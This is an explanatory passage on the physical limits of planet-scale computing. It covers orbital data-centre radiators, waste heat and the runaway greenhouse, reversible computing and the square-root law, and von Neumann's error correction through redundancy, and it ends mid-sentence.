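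Companies now planning data centres in orbit face the same problem on a small scale. In December 2026 Nvidia and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, an enclosure for 72 of Nvidia's AI processors in low Earth orbit. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) reports that Nvidia is aiming for a third of the mass and volume of the equivalent rack on the ground, and names radiators among the things that will determine what it can do. Several engineering proposals give figures for radiators:

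- *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes computing nodes strung along a tether. Each node sheds about 2 kilowatts through a panel of 2 by 3 metres that weighs around 5 kilograms, while its electronics run at about 80 °C. That is 333 watts per square metre of panel and 400 watts per kilogram.
- *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite with a one-sided radiator at 20 to 30 °C that sheds 370 watts per square metre. The whole satellite would need about 43,000 square metres of radiator, equal to a square with sides of 208 metres.
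- Google's proposal, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), would use heat pipes and radiators. It estimates that one band of low orbits in near-constant sunlight has room for terawatts of computing. At 370 watts per square metre, each terawatt would need 2,700 square kilometres of radiator, about the area of Luxembourg.

A hotter radiator can be smaller, because the power it radiates grows as the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Raising that temperature by 1% reduces the area needed by about 4%. But *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) warns that running hotter also shortens the life of the chips and makes them leak more current. A radiator near Earth also absorbs sunlight, both direct and reflected from the planet, and the infrared that Earth emits. According to *Orbital Data Centers*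 (2026), a radiator that absorbs 20% as much heat as it emits needs 25% more area, and one that absorbs 40% needs 67% more.

Opinions differ on whether cooling rules out large data centres in orbit. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out that a vacuum is a good insulator and expect gigawatts of computing to need several square kilometres of radiating fins. In a sequel they conclude that poor cooling and the energy used by launches prevent orbital computing from growing large enough to help. Longest Path Search's *Cooling in space* (2026) considers cooling quite feasible.

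The radiator figures support the second view. Zhu and Zhu's figure of several square kilometres of radiator per gigawatt is about right, but the solar panels would need to be somewhat larger still. A solar cell that converts 20% of sunlight produces 272 watts per square metre at Earth's distance from the Sun, while each square metre of the one-sided radiator sheds 370 watts. The 16-megawatt design places both on the same structure. Mass isn't a serious obstacle either. BGR's *The Physics Challenges Holding Back Orbital Data Centers* reports that SpaceX is aiming for more than 100 kilowatts of computing per metric ton. Radiators that shed 400 watts per kilogram would account for about a quarter of that ton.

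The same reasoning applies to a machine of any size made of thin, well-separated sheets. A black sheet that faces the Sun at Earth's distance and radiates from both sides settles at 331 K, or 58 °C. So a sheet that computes with the sunlight it collects won't overheat. The risk comes from concentrating power, either by packing hardware into a ball or by burning fuel in one place.

Radiators can also add cooling with little matter. If each kilogram of radiator sheds 400 watts, doubling the heat a bare Earth can shed at 300 K would take 6 × 10¹⁴ kg of radiators, about a ten-billionth of Earth's mass. Shedding the Sun's whole output would take roughly 10²⁴ kg, or 16% of Earth's mass, and a machine on that scale would need most of its matter for radiating surface.

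### A planet with oceans

Earth today can shed far less extra heat than a bare rock. When a wet planet warms, more water evaporates, and the vapour blocks more of the infrared from the ground. Eventually the only infrared that escapes to space comes from a high, cool layer of air whose temperature hardly changes however hot the ground becomes. The planet then can't radiate any faster. If it takes in more heat than it can radiate, it warms until the oceans have evaporated. Climate scientists call this a runaway greenhouse.

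Published values of the cap for a planet of Earth's mass range from 280 to 310 watts per square metre, according to *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026). It cites a detailed calculation by Goldblatt and colleagues in 2013 that gave 282. Earth already absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight, the figure in *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012). The room left for a machine is therefore:

(282 − 240) W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² = 2.1 × 10¹⁶ W

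This is about a thousand times humanity's present energy use and an eighth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. With the highest published cap, it would be 3.6 × 10¹⁶ W.

The threshold is approximate. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) traces the cap to models that treat the atmosphere as pure steam, whereas Earth's air is mostly nitrogen and has dry regions through which more infrared escapes. Clouds could also change how much sunlight the planet absorbs. Still, the runaway is hard to stop once it starts. *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023) used a three-dimensional climate model of an ocean-covered planet. The researchers increased the sunlight in steps until the warming sustained itself, then held the sunlight constant and let the ocean evaporate.

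Carbon dioxide is less likely than waste heat to start a runaway greenhouse effect, even though it currently warms Earth much more. Energy from fuel adds to the heat that the planet has to radiate once its temperature settles, while carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter without increasing that amount.

In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put humanity's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. They calculate that if energy use grew by 1% a year from the start of industrialization, waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

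Balbi and Lingam's basic formula is (T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + Q/S, where T₀ is the surface temperature before the extra heat, Q is the extra heat per square metre and S is the sunlight absorbed per square metre. For Earth, with T₀ at 288 K and S at 238 W/m², 42 W/m² of extra heat would raise the temperature by 12 K. They expect such results to be too low because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere. One such change is an increase in water vapour, which could turn the 12 K rise into runaway warming.

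Even much less heat than this would be a disaster for life. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 6 K of rapid warming could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 K could make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. The formula gives 6 K of warming at about 20 watts per square metre, or 10¹⁶ W over the whole planet. Since the formula underestimates warming, less heat than that would probably be enough.

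Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway. The extra heat comes from light that Earth now reflects, about 30% of the total. If black collectors above the clouds absorbed all the sunlight, Earth would take in 340 watts per square metre, well over the cap. Collectors on the ground would add much less heat, because clouds and air reflect most of that 30%.

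A machine could shed more heat than the cap allows without removing the oceans. If it blocked all sunlight to Earth, the planet could shed 1.4 × 10¹⁷ W of machine heat before a runaway began, nearly seven times as much as with sunlight. Radiators above the atmosphere would avoid the cap entirely, if the machine could get its heat up to them.

### Boiling the oceans

The oceans have a mass of 1.43 × 10²¹ kg and an average temperature of about 4 °C. Warming a kilogram of seawater by one kelvin takes about 4,000 joules, and turning it into steam at 100 °C takes another 2.26 million. Boiling all of it would therefore take:

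(96 × 4,000 + 2.26 × 10⁶) J/kg × 1.43 × 10²¹ kg = 3.8 × 10²⁷ J

Evaporation accounts for about 85% of this. In practice, the steam would press down on the remaining water and raise its boiling point, but that would change the total by less than a factor of two.

Deuterium could provide enough fuel, since the oceans hold about 4,500 times the energy needed to boil them in that form. Known uranium resources could provide less than a thousandth of the energy needed to boil the oceans, even in breeder reactors.

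The planet keeps radiating at its capped rate, so only the heat above the runaway threshold goes into the water. How long the water takes to heat up therefore depends on how much heat the machine adds.

| Heat added | Multiple of present human energy use | Time to boil the oceans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ W | 1 | never, since Earth radiates it away |
| 4.3 × 10¹⁶ W | 2,000 | 5,600 years |
| 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 9,000 | 800 years |
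| 1.7 × 10¹⁸ W | 90,000 | 70 years |
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ W | 6 million | 1 year |

The last row shows why a machine might boil the oceans to compute faster for a year. Water absorbs a lot of heat as it evaporates, so the oceans could serve as a single-use coolant. Over a year, they could absorb heat about 500 times as fast as a bare Earth can radiate it at 300 K. Afterwards, steam would surround the planet and it would lose heat very slowly. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* cites models in which the cap on heat loss holds until the surface reaches about 1,900 K. Boiling the oceans would therefore make sense only if the machine could finish its work or move into space within the year, because it would lose the use of Earth's surface as a radiator.

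### Claims about AI's waste heat

Some recent work puts heat limits much closer to the present. Zhu and Zhu argue that thermodynamics and Earth's limited capacity for heat will be the main constraint on AI in the coming decades. Their sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), gives humanity less than 6.5 years before it crosses a critical threshold. The calculation has three steps:

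1. They place Earth 0.3 °C below 1.5 °C of warming, which they treat as a tipping point. Warming the planet by one degree takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 1.42 × 10²³ joules remain.
2. Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates. Over a year, that adds up to 2.19 × 10²² joules.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is right, but it describes climate change, and almost none of the heat comes from computers. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor". Even "minor" overstates it, because all human energy use releases only about 3% as much heat as the imbalance stores each year, and data centres release about 1/12,500 as much. Another preprint, *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), repeats the 6.5-year figure and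 calls the whole imbalance "waste heat", though nearly all of it is heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping.

Zhu and Zhu also suggest that heat from unrestrained AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. For that to happen, AI's heat output would have to average 10 to 20 times that of all human energy use today over the whole period. No plausible construction programme could come close to that in the time.

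Nachtrieb and Smith use the term "Kelvin limit" for the point at which waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. They calculate that energy use growing at 15% a year would reach this limit in 67 years, when people would be releasing about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ W, or 22,000 times as much heat as today. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, calls 67 years an upper bound because Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface got that hot.

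Nachtrieb and Smith's model leaves out the cap that water vapour puts on outgoing infrared, which would bring the date forward. At the same growth rate, waste heat would reach the runaway threshold of 2.1 × 10¹⁶ W in about 46 years. If only data centres grew that fast, rather than all energy use, their heat alone would take about 86 years to reach the threshold and about 67 to match the warming effect of today's added greenhouse gases. At 2% growth, closer to the historical rate for all energy, the threshold is some 350 years away. The 67-year figure is therefore an upper bound only if one accepts the growth rate. The limit applies only to heat released on Earth, so computing in space would avoid it.

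According to an informal estimate that comes up in discussions of advanced AI, 16 kilograms of molecular machines per person, for ten billion people, would release enough heat to melt the polar ice caps if the machines drew 10 kilowatts per kilogram. The total is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ W, or about 3 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is 80 times humanity's present energy use and slightly more than the heating effect of the greenhouse gases people have added so far.

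Earth's ice sheets contain roughly 2.7 × 10¹⁹ kg of ice, and melting it would take about 9 × 10²⁴ joules. Even if all the machines' heat went into the ice, melting it would take about 180 years, and in practice most of the heat would escape to space. By this estimate, though, relatively little hardware could overheat a planet. The machines would reach the runaway threshold at 210 kilograms per person instead of 16. Their total mass would then be about 2 × 10¹² kg, less than a trillionth of Earth's, so a machine using this much power per kilogram would run out of cooling on Earth long before it ran out of matter.

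## Can reversible computing escape the energy and heat limits?

A computer limited by cooling can add radiators or release less heat per operation. The Landauer limit applies only to operations that discard information, so a computer that discarded none could release less than kT ln 2 per step. It would still release some heat, because moving parts and charges meet friction. But friction, unlike erasure, produces less heat per operation at lower speeds, so a machine with more hardware can run each part more slowly and compute more for the same heat.

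### A gate that loses nothing

The table compares an AND gate with a Toffoli gate, a reversible gate named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli.

| Inputs a and b | AND gate output | Toffoli gate outputs, with third input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

An AND gate loses information because three of its four input pairs give 0. If all four pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry 2 bits and the output carries 0.81 bits on average. A circuit that keeps the output and overwrites the inputs therefore discards 1.19 bits and must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat.

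The Toffoli gate passes its first two inputs through unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. When the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs. When the third input is 1, the third output is the opposite of AND, an operation that is enough on its own to build any digital circuit. All eight possible sets of inputs give different outputs, so the gate loses no information, and a second Toffoli gate placed after the first restores the original inputs. In *Conservative Logic* (1982), Fredkin and Toffoli developed a general model of computing based on gates that are reversible, as physical laws are.

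### Compute, copy, run backwards

The extra outputs soon become a problem. A long calculation with Toffoli gates fills the memory with leftover bits, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Landauer concluded that keeping the leftovers only postpones the cost. In 1973 Charles Bennett, in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to remove them without erasing anything:

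1. The machine runs the calculation and records enough about each step to undo it.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory. Copying onto a blank loses no information.
3. It runs the first stage backwards, using the record to undo each step, until the record is blank again.

To multiply 12 by 13 and keep only the input and the answer, for example, a machine might first calculate 12 × 3 = 36 and 12 × 10 = 120, then add them to get 156. It copies 156 to a blank register and subtracts 36 and 120 from the original total, leaving zero. Finally, it calculates 12 × 10 and 12 × 3 again and subtracts the results from the registers that hold 120 and 36, which returns both to zero.

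This takes about twice as many steps as the ordinary calculation. The machine generally has to keep the input too, because many different inputs could have given the same answer. If the input can be worked out from the answer, Bennett's seven-stage version removes the input as well.

A machine that works indefinitely still accumulates answers and data from its sensors. It has to store them, which takes matter, or erase them, which releases at least the Landauer limit of heat per bit. Reversible computing helps most when a calculation takes many steps and produces little that the machine needs to discard.

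### The price in memory

The record needs an entry for every step, so a job with a trillion steps needs a trillion entries, even if the ordinary version used only a million memory cells.

Bennett reduced this by dividing the job into segments. After each segment the machine saves a checkpoint (a copy of its working memory), undoes the segment and reuses the space that held the record. If the job has v steps, uses s cells of working memory and runs in n segments, the extra storage is:

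v/n + ns

The first term is the storage for one segment's record, and the second is the storage for the checkpoints. The total is smallest, at 2√(vs), when n = √(v/s). With a trillion steps and a million cells, the machine would use 1,000 segments and two billion cells of extra storage, 500 times less than before. The machine must finally reverse the whole sequence to remove the checkpoints, so it performs every step twice forward and twice backward.

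*Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* (Bennett, 1989) describes a scheme that nests this procedure inside itself. The machine computes the first half of the job and saves a checkpoint at the midpoint. It computes the second half from there, then repeats the first half to cancel the midpoint checkpoint. It divides each half in the same way. Doubling the length of the job therefore triples the work but adds only one checkpoint. A job of 1,024 segments needs 11 checkpoints instead of about a thousand, but it takes 59,049 segment runs, about 58 times the work of the ordinary calculation. Dividing each level into more than two parts saves time but takes more memory.

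A machine can also save memory by accepting some heat. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* identifies memory, rather than time, as the main limitation of Bennett's approach, and analyses how much memory a machine saves by erasing some of its checkpoints. At the other extreme, Lange, McKenzie and Tapp proved in 2000 that any computation can be made reversible with no extra memory, a result that *Fully Characterizing Lossy Catalytic Computation* (2024) builds on. Their method can take exponential time in the size of the memory, so it solves the memory problem more in theory than in practice.

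These overheads are an argument against reversible computing when heat doesn't matter. In *Reversibility for Efficient Computing*, Frank (1999) proves that a purely reversible machine is less efficient than an ordinary one if only steps and memory are counted. He argues that the comparison changes once it includes the physical resources needed to remove heat. The memory overhead also means a planet-sized computer needs more matter, since every checkpoint needs hardware to store it.

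### Why a reversible machine still gives off heat

In principle, a machine could compute at full speed without releasing any heat. Fredkin and Toffoli imagined one made of perfectly hard billiard balls on a frictionless table, with walls placed so that the collisions act as logic gates. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, describes it as computing at finite speed with no dissipation and no errors. But the balls would have to move with impossible precision. Bennett calculated, as quoted by Earley, that the changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise their motion within a few hundred collisions. The machine could correct the balls' paths, but correction discards information and so releases heat.

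A practical design has to tolerate disturbances and keep pushing the calculation forward against them. The heat per step is then usually proportional to the speed, for quite different kinds of machine:

- A part that moves slowly through a fluid meets drag in proportion to its speed. If each step covers the same distance, doubling the speed doubles the heat per step.
- A wire of resistance R that delivers a charge Q in time t carries a current of Q/t. It gives off (Q/t)² × R × t = Q²R/t, so halving the time doubles the heat.
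- A molecular computer steps forwards and backwards at random as other molecules hit it. A slight excess of fuel molecules makes forward steps more common. Bennett calculates that spending an energy ε per step, where ε is less than kT, produces a net speed of Fε/kT, where F is the rate of the forward reaction. The heat per step is therefore kT times the net speed divided by F.

Without fuel, the molecular computer would move forward and backward at random, and would take about a million steps to first reach the end of a thousand-step job. Bennett's example from nature is RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA and can run in either direction. Genetic machinery dissipates about 5 to 50 kT per step because cells run it close to its top speed. That is far more than the physical minimum, but Bennett estimated that it was ten orders of magnitude less than the electronic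 computers of 1973 dissipated.

A possible exception is a quantum system with no thermal contact with its surroundings, in which dissipation can fall exponentially as switching slows. Pidaparthi and Lent studied this case, and Earley reports that the usual relationship between heat and speed returned when they added contact with the environment. Earley thinks the effect could be useful only in a narrow range of conditions, if at all.

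### The square-root law

Each step in a reversible machine releases heat in proportion to the machine's speed, and this determines how much a large machine can compute. Suppose the machine has N elements that each take f steps per second. Each step then releases heat cf, where c is a constant that depends on the technology.

1. One element takes f steps per second and releases cf in each, so it gives off cf² watts.
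2. All the elements together give off Ncf² watts. This can't exceed H, the heat that the machine can shed.
3. The fastest speed the machine can sustain is therefore f = √(H/Nc).
4. The total rate is Nf = √(NH/c).

An irreversible machine that releases a fixed heat e per operation can perform at most H/e operations per second, where H is the rate at which its cooling removes heat. Adding hardware does not raise this limit, whereas a reversible machine's rate depends on both its hardware and its cooling.

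If the machine is a solid ball, N grows with its volume V and H with its surface area A, so the reversible rate is proportional to √(AV), while the irreversible rate is proportional to A alone. Doubling the ball's radius multiplies the irreversible rate by 4 and the reversible rate by 5.7. Frank obtained this result in 1999 and wrote that the reversible machine's advantage grows with the square root of its diameter.

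### A hundred times more matter

Suppose a reversible machine acquires a hundred times as much hardware but can't shed any more heat.

| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of elements | × 100 |
| Speed of each element | ÷ 10 |
| Total steps per second | × 10 |
| Heat per step | ÷ 10 |
| Total heat | unchanged |

The same hardware would not help an irreversible machine already limited by cooling. But if the new hardware enlarged a solid ball and increased its surface area, the irreversible machine would gain a factor of 22 and the reversible one a factor of 46.

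The first section's formula, which takes the smallest of the limits set by power, heat and mass, therefore doesn't fit a reversible machine. In √(NH/c), increasing either hardware or cooling by 1% gives about 0.5% more computing, so neither is the only limit. Power works the same way as cooling, because a machine in a steady state gives off heat at the same rate as it draws power.

Extra hardware helps a reversible machine less than it would help a machine with unlimited cooling, because each tenfold gain in computing takes a hundredfold increase in hardware. Radiators can provide the same gain with much less matter. Doubling a bare Earth's cooling would take 6 × 10¹⁴ kg of radiators and give a reversible machine 41% more computing, provided that it had the power to use them. Getting the same gain from hardware would mean doubling the hardware, which would take another 6 × 10²⁴ kg if the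 machine already filled the planet. It would therefore make sense to add radiators first. Extra hardware becomes the better choice when the machine is using all the power it can get, because more radiators would then have no heat to shed.

The square-root law also stops applying when the machine has so little hardware that it can cool every element at top speed. Its rate is then proportional to its hardware, so matter is the limit. Running the elements more slowly raises the total rate only when the machine has more hardware than it can cool at top speed.

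A reversible machine with a fixed stock of fuel can also do more computing in total by running more slowly. If it spreads energy E evenly over time t, it can complete √(NEt/c) steps. Spreading the fuel over a century instead of a year would give it ten times as many steps, while an irreversible machine would gain no extra steps.

### Can any machine do better?

The short derivation above assumes that heat is proportional to speed, and Earley argues that no design can avoid this. Her proof gives √(AV) as the upper limit for quantum machines, machines made of moving classical parts, and molecular machines that work by random motion. It strengthens Frank's result, which showed what one class of reversible machines could achieve.

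In the quantum case, warmth from the surroundings disturbs the machine's state, and the probability of an error grows with the square of the time since the last check. Checking twice as often therefore halves the number of errors per second. But quantum mechanics limits how many times per second a system can change state, whether to check or to calculate, to roughly its energy divided by Planck's constant. The machine's available energy, including the energy in its mass, grows with its volume. The heat from errors is proportional to the square of the computing rate, divided by the checking rate. Since the surface area A limits the heat and the volume V limits the checking, the computing rate can grow no faster than √(AV).

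If the machine is too warm or can't check for errors often enough, errors build up in proportion to time. Checking more often then doesn't help, and the machine's computing rate is proportional to its surface area, as it is for an irreversible machine.

For classical machines, Earley calculates how much energy the computing parts lose when they collide with surrounding particles. Fast parts lose energy in proportion to the cube of their speed, so the limit on computing grows only with area. Heavy, slow parts lose energy in proportion to the square of their speed, so the limit grows as √(AV). She also shows that a molecular machine does the most computing within its heat budget when all its parts advance at the same average rate.

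The proof assumes a maximum density and a maximum flow of power through each square metre of the surface enclosing the machine. Fins and folds inside that surface, like crowded radiator panels, don't add to its area, but placing radiators far from the hardware enlarges the surface and raises the limit.

Gravity changes the law only for machines much larger than a planet. For matter as dense as water, Earley finds that the law changes at a radius of 4 × 10¹¹ metres, 2.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun, where a solid ball would be close to collapsing into a black hole. Beyond that size the best arrangement is a hollow shell, whose maximum rate grows first as the radius to the power 1.5 and eventually only in proportion to the radius. Ordinary matter would become a problem at a much smaller size, since a ball of hydrogen about 80 times as massive as Jupiter becomes a star. An Earth-sized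 computer has less than one sixty-thousandth of the radius at which the law changes, so √(AV) applies to it.

### An Earth-sized example

Earley illustrates the law with molecular components 10 nanometres across that each attempt one step per second, forwards or backwards. She calls this fairly conservative. In a ball one metre in radius that sheds 500 watts per square metre, the surplus of forward steps over backward ones could be up to 40% of all attempts.

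An Earth-sized ball would hold about 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ such components. At 300 K its bare surface can shed 2.3 × 10¹⁷ W. For a machine of this kind, the total rate is:

√(HNλ/2kT) = √(2.3 × 10¹⁷ × 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ × 1 / (8.3 × 10⁻²¹)) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁴¹ steps per second

Here λ is the number of steps each component attempts per second. The result is about 2,000 times the 8 × 10³⁷ erasures per second that the same surface allows at the Landauer limit. Bennett's overhead would reduce this advantage, because a reversible machine needs at least twice as many steps for the same job.

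Each component would make one net step every 1.7 hours. If the components attempted a million steps per second instead of one, the total rate of progress would rise by a factor of a thousand, and each component would advance about once every six seconds. The total rate grows only with the square root of the attempt rate because faster components must share the same heat budget.

Running slowly also makes the planet's interior easier to use, because each cubic metre gives off so little heat that the coolant pipes could be very small. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a less extreme example, in which slowing quantum-dot logic to about 3% of full speed cuts its heat a thousandfold. By Sandberg's formula, working hardware could then fill 86% of a ball one kilometre in radius, up from 0.5%.

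### What people have built

Adiabatic circuits, the most developed reversible hardware, move charge slowly and recover most of its energy. A conventional logic circuit connects a wire to a fixed voltage and lets the charge flow in quickly. Half of the energy becomes heat at once, and the other half becomes heat when the wire discharges. An adiabatic circuit gradually raises the voltage and then lowers it, so that the charge flows back to the supply.

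How much this saves depends on how slowly the voltage rises compared with the circuit's natural charging time, which is its resistance multiplied by its capacitance. Charging the wire produces about 2% as much heat as sudden charging if the rise takes 100 times that long, and 0.2% if it takes 1,000 times that long. The transistors have to operate without any sudden jump in voltage, and the logic has to be reversible, because a circuit that discards a bit can't recover the energy tied to it.

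Engineers made working reversible chips in the 1990s. Frank describes a simple reversible parallel processor that his group fabricated, and a programming language and compiler for reversible machines. The RevComp Project, a collection of his group's work, describes the group's machine as the first parallel adiabatic computer that could scale optimally, provided its transistors leaked very little current.

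Later progress has been slower than the theory might suggest. *Introduction to Reversible Computing*, from about 2005, says that circuits could in theory reuse nearly 100% of their signal energy, but its list of unsolved problems includes the need for cheap, fast switches that lose far less energy than transistors. *The Reversible Computing (RC) Scaling Path* reports that engineers now have design methods for both semiconducting and superconducting circuits. Yet *Fundamental Physics of Reversible Computing*, a talk given 59 years after Landauer's paper, says that physicists had paid little attention to how efficient practical reversible hardware could be at a given speed. The constant c in the square-root law represents that relationship, so nobody can yet confidently predict how well a large machine would perform.

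Other research replaces transistors. Sandia National Laboratories' *Michael P. Frank* page lists work from 2022 and 2023 on superconducting circuits that carry bits as moving quanta of magnetic flux, and on logic that uses skyrmions, tiny whirls in a magnetic material. Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas and colleagues have designed mechanical logic from rigid links and rotary joints that could in principle be as small as molecules. Their simulations suggest that it would use far less energy than electronics, but nobody has built it at that scale.

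Vaire Computing, a startup that Earley co-founded, is trying to make adiabatic chips commercially. It has produced test chips that recover some of their energy through a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. The important measurement is the energy used per operation, including losses in the resonator. Recovering half the energy cuts consumption by half, and recovering 99% cuts it to a hundredth. The most efficient conventional gates use about 35,000 times the Landauer limit per switch, so an adiabatic version would have to recover more than 99.997% to get below the limit. A chip with much lower recovery could still be worth selling, but it wouldn't show that the square-root law holds down to the energies a planet-sized machine would need.

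### Slow processors

One step every few seconds or hours is too slow to be useful for a job whose steps must be done in sequence, however many processors are available. A machine that must react quickly could run part of its hardware faster. But heat grows with the square of speed, so running 1% of the elements at ten times the usual speed produces about as much heat as all the rest. Earley describes machines that run at several speeds at once, including one with a slower reversible interior inside a thin irreversible shell that handles urgent work.

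In her alternative quantum design, only some of the elements compute at any time. These run at full speed whatever the size of the machine, while the rest of the volume can store data. The machine can even use its whole computing rate for one serial calculation. But the design depends on keeping quantum states intact throughout a very large machine, which is much harder than building slow molecular computers.

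### Communication between processors

Communication is a more serious problem for molecular machines. In the second part of *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley compares two processors that need to exchange information with two wagons on crossing tracks. Neither can pass the crossing until both are there. Each moves back and forth at random with only a slight tendency to go forward, so the first to arrive will almost certainly roll back before the other comes. A processor can't simply wait for the other, because forgetting how long it waited would discard information.

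If a processor attempts λ steps per second, and b is the fraction by which forward steps exceed backward ones, it makes net progress at a rate of bλ. But two processors can synchronise only at a rate of about b²λ, because both must be at the synchronisation point at once. For d processors, the rate is about bᵈλ. Earley finds that no arrangement of the synchronisation point allows a faster rate, and that the same limit applies to quantum machines.

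In the Earth-sized example, b is about 0.00016, so each component could communicate only about once every 1.2 years. Faster components wouldn't help, because a higher λ spreads the heat budget over more attempts, which lowers b and leaves b²λ unchanged. The whole machine could make roughly H/2kT, or 3 × 10³⁷, exchanges per second. This rate depends on the planet's surface area, not on how much hardware lies beneath it, so communication follows the same area law as irreversible computing.

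Earley proposes two ways around the problem. The machine can limit how many processors communicate at once and give them a larger share of the available energy, which can make communication as fast as independent work. Or the quantum design can run as a single serial computer that switches between tasks, as an ordinary computer does, so that separate processors never have to communicate. Earley (2021), in *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers*, also considers processors that share resources such as memory. She concludes that these interactions undermine the √(AV) law for molecular computers, but that a careful design can still scale better than an irreversible one.

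The gain from extra matter therefore depends on how much the processors must communicate. A search in which each processor runs a long calculation and returns a short answer could come close to the square-root law. A simulation in which every part needs frequent updates from its neighbours would gain much less, and might do no better than on an irreversible machine of the same size.

### Hardware that gives off heat while idle

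The square-root law also assumes that an element releases no heat when it isn't computing. Real transistors leak current all the time. If each element gives off l watts in this way, the heat budget becomes N(cf² + l) = H, and the total rate is:

√(N(H − Nl)/c)

The rate rises as the machine adds hardware, until leakage uses half of the heat budget. At that point the rate peaks at H/(2√(lc)), which is again proportional to the cooling alone. Adding more hardware would then slow the machine unless the extra hardware were switched off completely.

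An Earth-mass machine at 300 K can shed only 4 × 10⁻⁸ watts of heat per kilogram. Using all of its mass as active hardware would be worthwhile only if leakage stayed below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ watts per kilogram. A modern processor can leak more than a watt from a few grams of silicon, which is more than a billion times too much. Mechanical or superconducting logic might leak far less, but it would still suffer random internal damage, and Earley shows that repairing this damage eventually brings back the area limit in the same way.

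## What does it cost to keep so large a computer free of errors?

A planet-sized computer would have so many parts that even very rare faults would occur constantly. Earley's Earth-sized reversible machine could take about 10⁴¹ steps per second. At 10⁴⁰ steps per second, with a one in 10¹⁵ chance of error in each step, it would make 10²⁵ errors per second. It could prevent errors with better parts or repair them with spare ones, and these options require very different amounts of resources.

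### Where errors come from

- **Thermal noise.** Heat constantly jostles the machine's parts, and sometimes a random kick is strong enough to flip a bit. Cooling the machine makes such kicks rarer.
- **Quantum tunnelling.** A particle can occasionally cross an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Cooling doesn't prevent this, but wider barriers and heavier particles do.
- **Radiation.** Cosmic rays arrive from space, and radioactive atoms decay inside the hardware itself.
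- **Wear.** Atoms migrate and molecules rearrange, so parts stop working even if nothing hits them.

Earley points out that the number of errors starting inside a computer grows with its volume, which makes them the greater threat to a large machine. Outside influences have to enter through the surface, so their number grows no faster than the area that sheds heat, and a large machine can suppress them as easily as a small one.

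### Voting among unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes fail. He began with a memory cell that copies its bit back to itself every cycle, with probability ε of making a mistake. The chance that the bit is correct falls toward 50%, and its margin above 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each cycle. If ε is 1%, a bit that starts out correct has only a 57% chance of being correct after 100 cycles.

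The simplest remedy is to run three copies of a circuit and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 1%, that is 0.03%. But the part that counts the votes can also fail, so the result is never more reliable than that part.

Von Neumann found that repeated voting can hold errors down only if the voter fails less than one time in six. His general proof needs a failure rate below 0.73%, and it triples the hardware for each additional layer of logic. A circuit 100 layers deep would need about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as many parts. Von Neumann called this procedure impractical and proposed another, which he named multiplexing:

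1. A bundle of N wires carries each bit. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle represents 1, and if at most 7% are on, it represents 0.
2. N gates, one for each wire, perform each logical operation. This tends to increase the share of wires that are wrong.
3. Two more layers of N gates compare wires from the same bundle, after shuffling them, and push the share back toward 0% or 100%.

With large enough bundles, this works for any gate that fails less than 1.07% of the time. For gates that fail 0.5% of the time, von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the machine 1,600 times as reliable.

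A much larger machine needs only somewhat larger bundles. The eight-hour run involves 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, while a planet-sized machine doing 10⁴⁰ operations per second would do 3.2 × 10⁴⁷ in a year. By von Neumann's formula, an average of one error in that year would take bundles of about 55,000 wires, only four times as many as for the eight-hour run. But each gate in the original design would become 3 × 55,000 = 165,000 gates, so 99.9994% of the machine's capacity would go to error correction.

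This is the price of using parts that fail once in every 200 operations. A machine with better parts could avoid most of it.

### The energy barrier

A bit stays put because an energy barrier separates its two states. The chance that thermal noise carries the bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt, so a small increase in the barrier makes errors far rarer. If the machine makes one attempt per operation, an error chance of 10⁻¹⁵ requires:

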